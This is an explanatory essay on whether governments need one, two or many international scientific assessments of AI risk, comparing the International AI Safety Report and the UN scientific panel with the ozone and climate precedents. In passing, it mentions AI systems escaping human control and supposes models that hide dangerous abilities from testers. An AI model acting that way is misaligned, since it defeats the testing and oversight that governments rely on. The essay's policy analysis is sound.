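# One scientific assessment of AI risk or several

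## What a scientific assessment of AI risk is and who produces one

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge and summarise existing research for decision-makers. The experts usually do no new research. Governments have relied on such reports for decades. The best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies set up in 1988. Other bodies do similar work on radiation, chemicals and the ozone layer.

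The first international assessments of artificial intelligence came only after 2023, and two of them matter most. The *International AI Safety Report* (the Safety Report) grew out of a summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, chairs the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, whom the UN General Assembly appointed by vote in February 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the panel.

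Both cover a wide range of risks. In the Safety Report's second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts to systems that escape human control. Systemic risks, such as job losses, come from mass adoption. The evidence is uneven, since many scams have been documented, whereas concern about loss of control rests more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because rules made too early may be ineffective or even harmful, but the harm may already have happened by the time there is proof.

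### From studies to a judgement

A scientific assessment compares research findings and judges what they mean together. In its preliminary report of July 2026, for example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) considered whether AI is putting people out of work. One study found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data suggested almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel compared these findings and judged that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. It also listed the labour market among the subjects on which it could not yet draw a confident conclusion.

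Other experts might have interpreted the two findings differently. Perhaps something besides AI hurt young Americans, or Danish firms had not yet changed much about how they work. So it matters who judges the evidence and whether anyone else judges it too.

Testing a model is also different from assessing AI risk. A tester gives a particular system a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, and records how it does. This produces new data about one system on one occasion. Assessors ask what many such results mean together, and they can use only the results that testers share. The Panel's members point out that AI companies design most of the safety tests for their own products, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Research and assessment do overlap slightly. For their 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues used forecasts developed with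 the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

An assessment is harder to keep separate from policy advice. The usual formula, which the General Assembly took from climate science, is that an assessment should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It addresses questions that ministers face and describes the likely consequences of each choice, without recommending one. For example, Bengio and colleagues discuss open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They explain that nobody can recall such a model after release and that its safeguards are easier to remove. They add that open models bring benefits, especially to people with few resources. They leave governments to decide whether to restrict these models.

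In practice, a report can follow the formula and still nudge readers towards a policy. The UN Panel's preliminary report describes what "a balanced approach to AI governance" would draw on, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, states and scientists. Neither statement is a formal recommendation, but a diplomat looking for one could read them that way, and the second favours the organisation that houses the Panel.

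The most widely used tests of a good assessment come from David Cash and colleagues (2003), who asked in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* why some scientific advice affects decisions and some does not. They proposed three tests. An assessment is credible if its evidence and arguments are sound. It is relevant (they called this "salience") if it answers questions that decision-makers have. It is legitimate if the people affected believe that the process respected their values and interests and treated opposing views fairly.

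An assessment can pass one of these tests and fail another. Five specialists from one Californian university might write something accurate and useful about AI agents, but an official in Nairobi or Jakarta would still be entitled to ask who picked them. Cash and his colleagues also found that efforts to improve one quality often weakened the others. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, described the same trade-offs in AI. Including more countries and interests helps win political support but slows the work. Covering every topic that somebody cares about can make an assessment less coherent. Relying only on peer-reviewed papers excludes the most current information, because the companies hold it.

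### How the Safety Report comes together

The governments at Bletchley Park mandated the Safety Report to provide a common evidence base on the most advanced AI, and Britain, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition on 29 January 2025. Ninety-six experts worked on the full edition, according to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The team then issued shorter Key Updates, the second in November 2025, before publishing the second edition on 3 February 2026. That edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI.

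A little over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads worked under Bengio with a larger group from universities, research institutes and think tanks. None of the writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer, but developers took part in the review. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to 24 senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel, and reviewers from industry and civil society, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

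Governments give their views through that advisory panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one representative, according to Bengio and colleagues. The membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025 includes professors, such as Yi Zeng for China and Balaraman Ravindran for India, and serving officials, such as an adviser in the European AI Office and a deputy general counsel from the US Department of Commerce. By February 2026 the United States was no longer on the list of nominating countries.

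The nominees give "technical feedback only", which the writers use where they think it appropriate. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text, and the writing team has full discretion over its content. The UK government drew on the IPCC when it framed the drafting principles, but it left out the IPCC's best-known procedure, line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must agree on every sentence of a report's summary. No government therefore has a veto over the Safety Report, nor has any government endorsed its findings. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the states that supported it.

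The drafting principles date from February 2024. They ask the writers to aim for consensus, though the report can note dissenting views where differences persist, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page on the procedures. They also rule out policy recommendations. The principle that most shapes the content lets the writers use material that has not been peer reviewed (checked by other specialists, as journals require) if they judge it to be of high quality. The UK government accepted that the report would include some of this material because AI moves so quickly. For the first edition, the writers considered a source's originality, its impact, and how open it was about its methods, its limits and opposing views.

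The Safety Report probably needs this rule. Much of what people know about a new model comes from its developer's documents and from papers not yet published in a journal. A report limited to journal articles would describe systems that people had stopped using. But the rule also means that readers have to trust the writers to judge the quality of these sources, since no outside process has checked them.

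The Safety Report's scope has narrowed since 2025, when it also covered bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. For 2026 Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They explained that uncertainty is greatest there, which makes careful analysis most valuable, and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the new UN Panel. By narrowing its own scope, the Safety Report's team has already divided the work between the two bodies to some extent.

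The Bletchley governments left open who should host the Safety Report in the long term. Its secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five at Mila. The UK government (2025) agreed with participating countries to go on providing the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed", and expected discussions at the UN and among national AI safety institutes to inform the choice. The February 2026 edition was still owned by the British Crown and had the same hosts. This is a weakness in a report whose legitimacy depends on being international, even if nobody has shown that British officials influenced its content.

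### How the UN Panel works

UN member states set up the UN Panel in the opposite order, settling the legitimacy of its appointment before the science. They had promised such a body in the Global Digital Compact, a September 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, and created it on 26 August 2025 through General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

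Under the resolution, the Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. The Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Employees of AI companies are eligible, but UN employees are not. Every candidate must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

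The Panel's main task is to write one summary report a year on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. It can also write shorter briefs on single subjects when its members see fit. The co-chairs present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution created. They also update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

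The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI hears views, but its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for its first thematic brief. States choose the Panel's members and the Safety Report's advisers, but have no formal control over either text. In this respect, the two bodies are more like each other than either is like the IPCC.

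One limit in resolution 79/325 is that the Panel may not deal with military AI. Its members read this strictly. Their preliminary report leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it belongs to the military domain. It still includes misuse by terrorists or other private groups. The assessment with the broadest mandate in the field therefore omits some of the gravest uses of the technology.

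The second limit is time. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The first members' terms run until early 2029, so states will have a chance to change the Panel or let it lapse before those terms end.

The General Assembly deliberately kept the Panel's funding tight by telling the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources. It also invited voluntary contributions, on condition that they be public. Contributions for the preliminary report came from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. UN staff coordinate the secretariat. The editors who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administration, an arrangement meant to keep officials from influencing the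 content.

The members first met in March 2026 and had about three months to write the preliminary report. In that time they met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report is short as a result, with 58 pages and 386 references, each about a quarter of the Safety Report's total. The members support it as a "broad consensus", though they do not each endorse every point. They treat it as a baseline and plan a first comprehensive report in 2027, in time for the second Global Dialogue that May.

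Its reach is wide all the same. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
- the management and governance of AI

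The Safety Report also covers some of this, such as cyberattacks, biological misuse and the difficulty of keeping control of AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own). The members' central warning, that safeguards are not keeping up with capabilities, would fit there too. But the members also discuss subjects that would be out of place in that report. They describe an AI screening programme for diabetic eye disease that has reached more than 600,000 people in India. They report that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". They spend several pages on who owns the world's computing power. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters and China had 15%. A report on frontier risks with little on translation errors may be credible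 but not relevant to a health ministry in Addis Ababa.

The two bodies also share people. Only four of the UN Panel's 40 members also have roles in the Safety Report, but one of them, Bengio, is at the head of both. The German researcher Bernhard Schölkopf and the Brazilian researcher Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Ravindran is India's nominee to its advisory panel. The UN's nominee to that advisory panel is Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat. Bengio's dual role makes it easier for the two bodies to coordinate, but it also makes it harder to treat them as independent opinions.

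### Other bodies that assess AI risk

There are many others besides these two. Five often come up in discussions of who should assess AI, and their purposes differ a good deal.

| Body | Mandate | Scope | Who controls the text | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Advise the UN Secretary-General | All of science and technology, AI included | Outside scientists and chief scientists of UN agencies | Short briefs as topics arise |
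| OECD | Supply data and analysis to member governments | AI policy, incidents, capabilities, jobs | Staff and expert groups, under committees of member states | Continuous |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test advanced models and study safeguards for the UK government | Security risks of the most capable models | Government staff | Irregular reports |
| Scientific panel under the EU AI Act | Advise EU regulators and alert them to systemic risks | Mainly general-purpose AI models | Independent experts whom the European Commission selects | On request, or when a risk calls for an alert |
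| Singapore Consensus | Set priorities for AI safety research | Technical safety research | Researchers who met in Singapore in April 2025 | Document of May 2025, no fixed cycle |

Hardly any of this work is assessment in the strict sense. The AI Security Institute mostly produces new evidence. The EU panel advises a regulator on what to look into. The Singapore Consensus lists problems for researchers to work on, and the list is based on a view of the risks but doesn't set out the evidence for that view. The OECD comes closest, but it spreads its findings over many publications and answers to its member governments.

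Several of them also contribute to the two main reports. The OECD supplied the Safety Report's scenarios for 2030, and the UN Panel's members cite the OECD's database of AI incidents. The AI Security Institute houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat. Because these bodies draw on one another, counting them is not enough to show that the world already has many independent assessments.

### The question

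Neither of the two main arrangements is settled. The Safety Report does not yet have a permanent host, and the UN Panel's mandate comes up for review in the session that begins in September 2027. Meanwhile, pressure on governments to act is growing. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to put AI safeguards in place within a year, as reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments will want to know which assessment of the risks to base those safeguards on.

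Would the world be better served by one assessment of AI risk, two coordinated ones, or many? Governments could merge the work into one authoritative assessment, as they largely did for climate change. They could keep two and have them agree on who covers what and when. The Carnegie Endowment recommended roughly this before the UN Panel existed, proposing a broad UN report with member states deeply involved and a faster annual report on advanced AI led by independent scientists. Or governments could welcome many uncoordinated assessments and rely on disagreement among them to expose mistakes.

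## The case for one authoritative assessment

The idea of a single scientific panel on AI slightly predates the two main bodies. On 27 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit, seven well-known figures published *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). They included Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. They modelled the panel on the IPCC and wanted experts from around the world to evaluate regularly what AI can do, where it is heading and what dangers it brings. The panel would begin as a "purely fact-finding exercise" with no power to regulate, and would leave subjects other than safety and security to other bodies.

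In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts convened by Secretary-General António Guterres, recommended a panel with a much wider scope. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, proposed that the panel assess AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties every year. The panel would also publish quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. Minkara (2026), who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington, says this recommendation led directly to the UN Panel.

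People who agreed that the world needed a panel already disagreed about what it should cover. The 2023 plan looks a lot like today's Safety Report, and the 2024 plan became the UN Panel. Anyone who wants to merge the two will have to settle that disagreement first.

Suleyman and his co-authors expected their panel to complement national safety institutes, and the UN's advisers wanted theirs to work with the OECD. Both groups wanted a common reference, which is not quite the same as a single assessment, and neither asked other assessors to stop work. The case for a single assessment also depends on the claim that further assessments do harm. The best evidence for that claim comes from assessments of the ozone layer.

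### Why negotiators want a shared reference

Imagine that 50 governments are negotiating a rule on when developers must test whether a new model could help bioterrorists. Brazil's delegates have read a report that concludes the danger is serious, and Japan's have read one that concludes it is unproven. Before they can discuss the rule, they have to settle whose experts to believe. Even if each side privately thinks the other's report is sound, neither can rely on the other to admit it once the bargaining starts. The governments need a starting point that they all accept and that each knows the others accept.

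One report can serve this purpose if governments recognise it before the talks begin. Guterres has often made this argument. He told the UN Panel's first meeting in March 2026 that its work would help decision-makers move "from competing claims to shared facts" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). A month earlier, in New Delhi, he warned that "without a common baseline, fragmentation wins", meaning that different regions would adopt incompatible policies and technical standards (UN News, *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development*, 2026).

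A government that accepts the report can still oppose the rule by objecting that testing costs too much or that foreign inspectors would threaten its sovereignty. But it has to make those objections openly, because it can't easily claim that the danger is imaginary. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres told reporters when the Panel released its preliminary report, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

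His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, went further and called the realities it described "impossible to set aside" (UN News, *The science is here*). That is too strong, because no government has approved the Panel's text and any of them can ignore it. A government that does so loses more if many others treat the report as settled, and less if it can point to a rival report that suits it better.

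The last argument for a single assessment is that money and experts are limited. The United Nations advisers wrote that pooling scientific knowledge is "most efficient at the global level" because it avoids duplicated work. They were also thinking of countries that have no assessors of their own. They found that seven countries had joined all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives they examined, while 118 had joined none. If there were many assessments, they could easily all come from rich countries. A foreign ministry without AI specialists can't write its own assessment and would struggle to judge between six written elsewhere.

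The point about duplicated effort is weaker, at least for now, because few experts besides Bengio work for both of the main bodies.

### How several ozone assessments became one

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people from ultraviolet light. Few scientists could check this. When the US Congress took up the subject in 1975, perhaps a hundred people in the world worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, according to NASA (2023).

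Governments and agencies nevertheless ordered one assessment after another. Robert Watson, the chemist who ran NASA's upper-atmosphere research from 1980, counted at least six or seven in about two years (*Interview with Robert Watson*, conducted in 1995 and published by Grundmann in 2015). They came from the European Commission, NASA, the US National Academy of Sciences, two UN agencies and the British government.

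*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reports that in 1979 an American panel more than doubled its estimate of the eventual ozone loss, from 7.5% to 16.5%, while British government experts called such estimates doubtful. When a member of parliament asked whether the British experts would now re-examine their findings, the minister replied that both groups had relied on similar evidence and reached reasonably similar estimates (Hansard, 1979). They differed in how much confidence they placed in those estimates. He promised only to keep the subject under review.

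Watson thought this was typical. In a passage that NASA quotes, he recalled that policymakers focused on the points where the reports differed, even when the reports "said basically the same thing". He told Grundmann that industry did this too.

Watson was well placed to change this, because the law required NASA to report to Congress on ozone every two years and NASA controlled about 70% of federal money for ozone research. He used the required report to bring in other agencies and then other countries. When Adrian Tuck, a British government scientist, said he couldn't join a NASA programme, Watson asked if he could join one run by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency. Tuck said he could, so the WMO became a sponsor.

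In 1983 and 1984 Watson brought 150 scientists from 11 countries into a series of workshops. Some had little to contribute, but according to the political scientist Karen Litfin, whose account NASA cites, the organisers hoped they would stir up interest in their own countries and make it harder to dismiss the results as "only American research".

The outcome was the 1985 ozone assessment, which had hundreds of contributors and came out in 1986. Its sponsors included two UN bodies, the British and German environment agencies and three American agencies. Watson said that none of them could review or censor the text, and he considered this the key to the assessment's success. He also said that some of the scientists' differences "almost seemed to disappear" once they met. Their models differed on how much ozone the world would lose, and where and when, but every model showed a loss at high altitude.

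Watson thought one document could include more than one opinion. He told Grundmann that if scientists held more than one view, the document should present more than one and show policymakers which had a large majority behind it. An advocate of a single AI assessment could make the same argument.

The diplomatic record fits his account. In March 1985, before the new assessment appeared, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which recognised the ozone problem but imposed no controls. In September 1987 they agreed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production and freeze the use of halons, a related group of chemicals. The US National Academies' 2007 review, *Case Studies of Global Change Assessments*, concluded that the earlier assessments had lacked the global legitimacy and credibility to support a treaty. It judged the 1985 assessment "essential to breaking ten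 years of policy deadlock", relying on Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, and Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003).

### What else could explain the treaty

The obvious rival explanation is the ozone hole. In May 1985 Joseph Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey reported huge seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. NASA's satellites had recorded them too, but its scientists had dismissed the readings as errors because their models predicted a gradual decline. Television news soon showed satellite images of a hole the size of the United States.

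Many accounts give the ozone hole most of the credit. Goodman and Bogart, in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, write that it prompted the Reagan administration to step up its talks with industry and foreign governments. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* also begins the story of coordinated action with the hole's discovery. Watson disagreed about the United States, where he said officials had already decided to push for a treaty, but he believed the hole mattered a great deal to the Europeans. He chaired the assessment and may have been inclined to overrate its influence, but he was also closer to events than most.

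The assessment can't have made the ozone hole persuasive, because it said little about the hole, on which research had barely started. It reported that models predicted a global ozone loss of 5 to 8% by the end of the twenty-first century, and up to 14% near the poles. Farman had already measured losses above 20%. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (Parson 2003) dates the first resolution of the claims about the hole and about worldwide ozone loss to the year after the Protocol. So governments signed before scientists had established that CFCs were to blame.

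The merger also didn't make the science more alarming or more certain. The new global forecast was lower than the American estimate of 1979, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, argues that governments acted when the science had become less certain and more contested. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate that the treaty imposed real costs to guard against "speculative future dangers". If they are right, it is hard to credit the treaty to a scientific consensus about how much damage CFCs would do. This is compatible with the case for a shared reference, because negotiators can start from an agreed account of what scientists don't know, provided that nobody brings a different one.

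Industry's position mattered too. Watson recalled that in the early 1980s manufacturers saw low forecasts and little political will, so they stopped looking for substitutes, which may have set the world back a decade. By 1986 and 1987 American industry supported international controls. The National Academies name this shift, along with changes in international politics, among the causes of the Protocol. They also credit the assessments with helping to change some participants' positions, so the two explanations overlap. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 deal a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, which later developments transformed.

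It seems that the merger removed an excuse for delay, while the ozone hole and industry's change of mind created pressure to act. Nobody can tell from one case how much each contributed. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978 without any shared international assessment, which suggests that a common reference matters mainly when countries have to act together. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, called the episode "remarkably particular", which is a reason to be cautious about drawing a general rule from it.

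### How climate scientists took up the model

The WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which had both sponsored the 1985 ozone assessment, created the IPCC in 1988 with the ozone talks in mind. The National Academies trace the idea partly to the Montreal negotiations. They add that several international conferences and the unusual weather of summer 1988 had made climate a higher political priority. By 1995 Watson was chairing one of the IPCC's working groups. Grundmann argues that climate policy's emphasis on scientific consensus goes back to Watson's work on ozone.

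The IPCC had an advantage over the early ozone assessors because it started before the negotiators did, so governments had little time to accumulate rival national reports of the kind that had held up the ozone talks. It published its first assessment in 1990, and formal talks on a climate treaty opened that December. Governments adopted the treaty in May 1992, and the IPCC has supplied its member states with findings ever since.

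Governments also share responsibility for the IPCC's conclusions, as they never did for the ozone assessment's. Their officials approve each summary line by line, so a minister who rejects one is rejecting something his own officials accepted. One drawback is time, since a full cycle of reports takes five to seven years.

Climate also shows that a shared reference can achieve little by itself. Governments agreed on one account of the science but still fought over who should pay. Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising for decades after 1992, whereas emissions of ozone-destroying chemicals fell sharply after 1987. Watson had said in 1995 that energy and farming policies would be harder to change than CFC use.

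### How far AI resembles ozone and climate

Governments do not approve the text of either the UN Panel's reports or the Safety Report. In this basic respect, both are closer to the 1985 ozone assessment than to the IPCC, although journalists often describe the Panel as AI's version of the IPCC, as in AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026). If governments accept the findings, it is because they trust the people and the process. Watson earned that trust for the ozone assessment by involving scientists from the countries that mattered. The United States had no nominee advising on the 2026 Safety Report, and a merged assessment that the US government didn't recognise would not be the shared starting point that its advocates want.

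Evidence on AI is also harder to get. Governments paid for the satellites and research flights that settled the ozone question, but much of the evidence on AI belongs to the companies. Suleyman and colleagues proposed a panel that would protect companies' intellectual property, so that developers would feel comfortable sharing information "at a high level of detail". This supports having a single body, because a company may be more willing to share information with one trusted panel than with six, and a panel that every government relies on would be awkward to refuse. However, the plan gave the panel no power to demand information from companies.

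The ozone assessments are a partial precedent. After the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a panel on technology and economics brought company engineers together in confidential working groups to find out which substitutes for CFCs would work. Nobody outside reviewed the results. The organisers trusted rival experts to catch one another's self-serving claims, and the groups nearly always reached agreement. The National Academies called this the one conspicuous success of its kind among the Protocol's assessments, and said it worked because the companies wanted the answers as much as the regulators did. An AI developer that reveals a dangerous capability may invite regulation or help a competitor, so its interests are less likely to match the assessors'.

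Experts on AI also agree on less than ozone scientists, whose models all pointed in the same direction. In May 2024 the United Nations advisers polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries on the harms they expected to grow over the next 18 months. Some 78% were concerned or very concerned about damage to the reliability of information, and 75% about states' use of AI in war. Fewer than half were as worried about AI systems acting in ways nobody intended. Answers also varied by region and gender.

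The poll is old for this field. It measured worry over a short period rather than beliefs about the evidence, and the UN Panel has since devoted its first thematic brief to loss of control. Still, it suggests that the choice of experts could change which risks a single report puts first. An advocate of one assessment would answer, as Watson does, that this is a reason to bring the experts together. That worked for ozone because the scientists mostly disagreed about quantities, which new measurements could settle. The same approach may not narrow disputes about whether a model's behaviour in a laboratory predicts what later systems will do.

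AI has no agreed unit of measurement either. Ozone assessors eventually combined the harmful chlorine and bromine in the upper atmosphere into a single number, and used it to show ministers what each policy option would achieve. Suleyman and colleagues proposed that their panel help produce measures of AI where agreed ones were missing. The panel would then be doing research as well as assessment, and the same experts would both choose the measures and interpret the results.

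AI keeps changing, with developers releasing new models every few weeks. The chemistry of the atmosphere was the same in 1986 as in 1974, so an assessment of it could take years without going out of date. If governments all rely on one AI report and it is a year old, every delegation will negotiate from the same outdated facts.

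## The case for two coordinated assessments

A faster report would ease that problem, but the quickest way to produce one is to let a few specialists write without waiting for governments, which then have less reason to accept the result. Starting from trade-offs like this one, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single process could supply everything the world needs from an assessment of AI risk, and that at least two should share the work.

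The proposal came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment held in July 2024 with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University. The paper's 24 signatories noted that they did not all agree on every point. They relied on their own judgement and on examples from older scientific bodies, and did not measure how well assessments perform. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng, had helped write the interim Safety Report, which the group wanted to see continued. At the time, the Safety Report had only a one-year mandate, and the UN Panel was a proposal in a draft agreement.

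### Five aims in conflict

An ideal assessment would cover every important effect of AI and appear at least once a year. It would include views from the whole world and be independent of governments and companies, but governments would accept it as a basis for action. Pouget and colleagues thought each of these aims would be hard to achieve, and that achieving them all together would be nearly impossible.

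A report only on the dangers of advanced AI would frustrate countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. These include many low-income countries, but also China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. If they ignored the report, its findings might never lead to international action. A broader report would interest them, but it would take longer to write and give governments more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might then complain that other subjects were crowding out the risks. A hint of this conflict came in May 2024, when Ireland's adviser to the interim Safety Report objected that its tone was "excessively negative".

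Including more countries also slows the work, partly because the writers have to handle evidence in many languages and formats. Keeping a report current is difficult because the writers have to use research that no journal has checked and data that companies choose to share, as the Safety Report's writers already do.

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that favours the proposal, gives figures for this dependence on industry. Companies produced 51 of the most notable AI models in 2023, and universities produced 15. The share of people with AI doctorates who stayed in universities fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% by 2022, when over 70% went to industry. So an assessment can lose its independence to companies as well as to governments.

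The sharpest conflict is between independence and government buy-in. Officials commit their governments to the IPCC's findings by approving them, but they also have national interests to protect. Pouget and colleagues expected these interests to do the most damage where the evidence is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely a future event is. They mention that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise, but they don't examine whether the critics are right.

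Some of these conflicts are harder to resolve than others. A panel with enough money can cover more subjects by hiring more people and giving each subject to a separate group. But a text that 195 governments must approve line by line will always take longer than one they don't have to approve. The need for government approval is therefore a stronger reason to have two bodies than the number of subjects.

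### A slow report and a fast one

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to produce a broad report on AI's risks and benefits over a cycle of several years. Scientists and government delegates would write it together, much as they do at the IPCC. The group valued the negotiation as well as the text, because the officials would meet again in other international talks and apply the findings to policy at home.

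They admitted that an IPCC for AI might be too ambitious, since later bodies modeled on the IPCC have been less influential. They also considered IPBES, the UN-linked platform on biodiversity, where governments scrutinize summaries less before approving them and experts can use indigenous knowledge and reports that have not been peer reviewed. This flexibility made IPBES's work somewhat less consistent and relevant.

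Pouget and colleagues liked the UN's committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, least of the models they considered. Governments give it data and comment on its drafts, but they don't approve its reports. Pouget and colleagues thought this worked partly because of three conditions that don't hold for AI: radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries sit on it.

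Independent academics would write a narrower report every year, alongside the UN report, on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions, but the academics would control the text, so they could discuss forecasts and scenarios that delegates would probably fight over. This report would continue the Safety Report's work, with more countries involved, steady funding and a permanent host institution.

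Suppose researchers discovered a way for models to hide dangerous abilities from testers. The independent report could explain the discovery within a year and say how sure scientists were about it. The UN report might take several more years to include it, but by then governments would have agreed on the wording. A minister could use the independent report to decide what to test now and cite the UN report later when negotiating a treaty.

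Pouget and colleagues thought the UN could write both reports, but they advised against it. They doubted that the UN could match the technical knowledge of the British institute that supported the Safety Report, and they expected the wider range of subjects to stretch the UN's resources. They also feared that politics would spread from the government-led report to the scientific one. They conceded that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable choice if the world could have only one report.

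### Who would host the fast report

The independent report needed an organisation to run its secretariat, and Pouget and colleagues judged three candidates on four criteria. Competence covers money, expertise and connections. Independence means drawing on many governments and companies without being controlled by any of them. Robustness is the ability to keep working when the host's members or funders quarrel. Global inclusiveness requires broad participation, including at least the countries that do most to develop and deploy advanced AI.

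| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. By 2024, ten countries and the European Union had promised to set them up and link them in a network. The British and American institutes had attracted good technical staff, but the others varied widely, and it was unclear whether the network would have a secretariat. Governments fund the institutes but created them to scrutinise AI companies independently. The network's members were few, friendly and mostly concerned with technical work, so it did well on robustness but badly on inclusiveness, and it was unclear whether China would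 join.

The OECD had the best claim to competence. It already publishes yearly expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and has worked on AI for years. But its 38 member states decide by consensus, which limits its independence, and they had begun to disagree about advanced AI. China is not a member and might not have been able to take part as an equal.

The International Science Council, a non-governmental body of scientific organisations from around the world, is further from national politics than the other two. It would have needed outside money for a project of this size, and its funders might have influenced the work or quarrelled with one another. Companies might also have taken it less seriously than a government-backed body.

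Pouget and colleagues offered these ratings only as a starting point and did not choose among the options. At least one rating now looks too generous. They rated the network "strong" for robustness on the assumption that friendly governments would stay on good terms, but the United States has since stopped nominating an adviser to the Safety Report. No one has yet found the permanent international home that the group called for, either.

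### How closely to link them

Pouget and colleagues wanted the two reports to support each other, with the UN gaining technical depth and the academics gaining political standing. They suggested that the UN and the host sign a memorandum of understanding in which the UN publicly requested the yearly report as an input to its own work. Each could give the other membership or observer status. They could also hold joint events, present work on shared subjects, and share some advisers, experts or staff.

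They warned against going much further. If the academics had to publish on the UN's timetable, a diplomatic delay would hold up their report too. If both bodies felt they had to agree, the academics might soften a finding that governments disliked. And if the UN relied on the independent report for everything it wrote about advanced AI, countries that had played little part in that report might reject the UN's own report.

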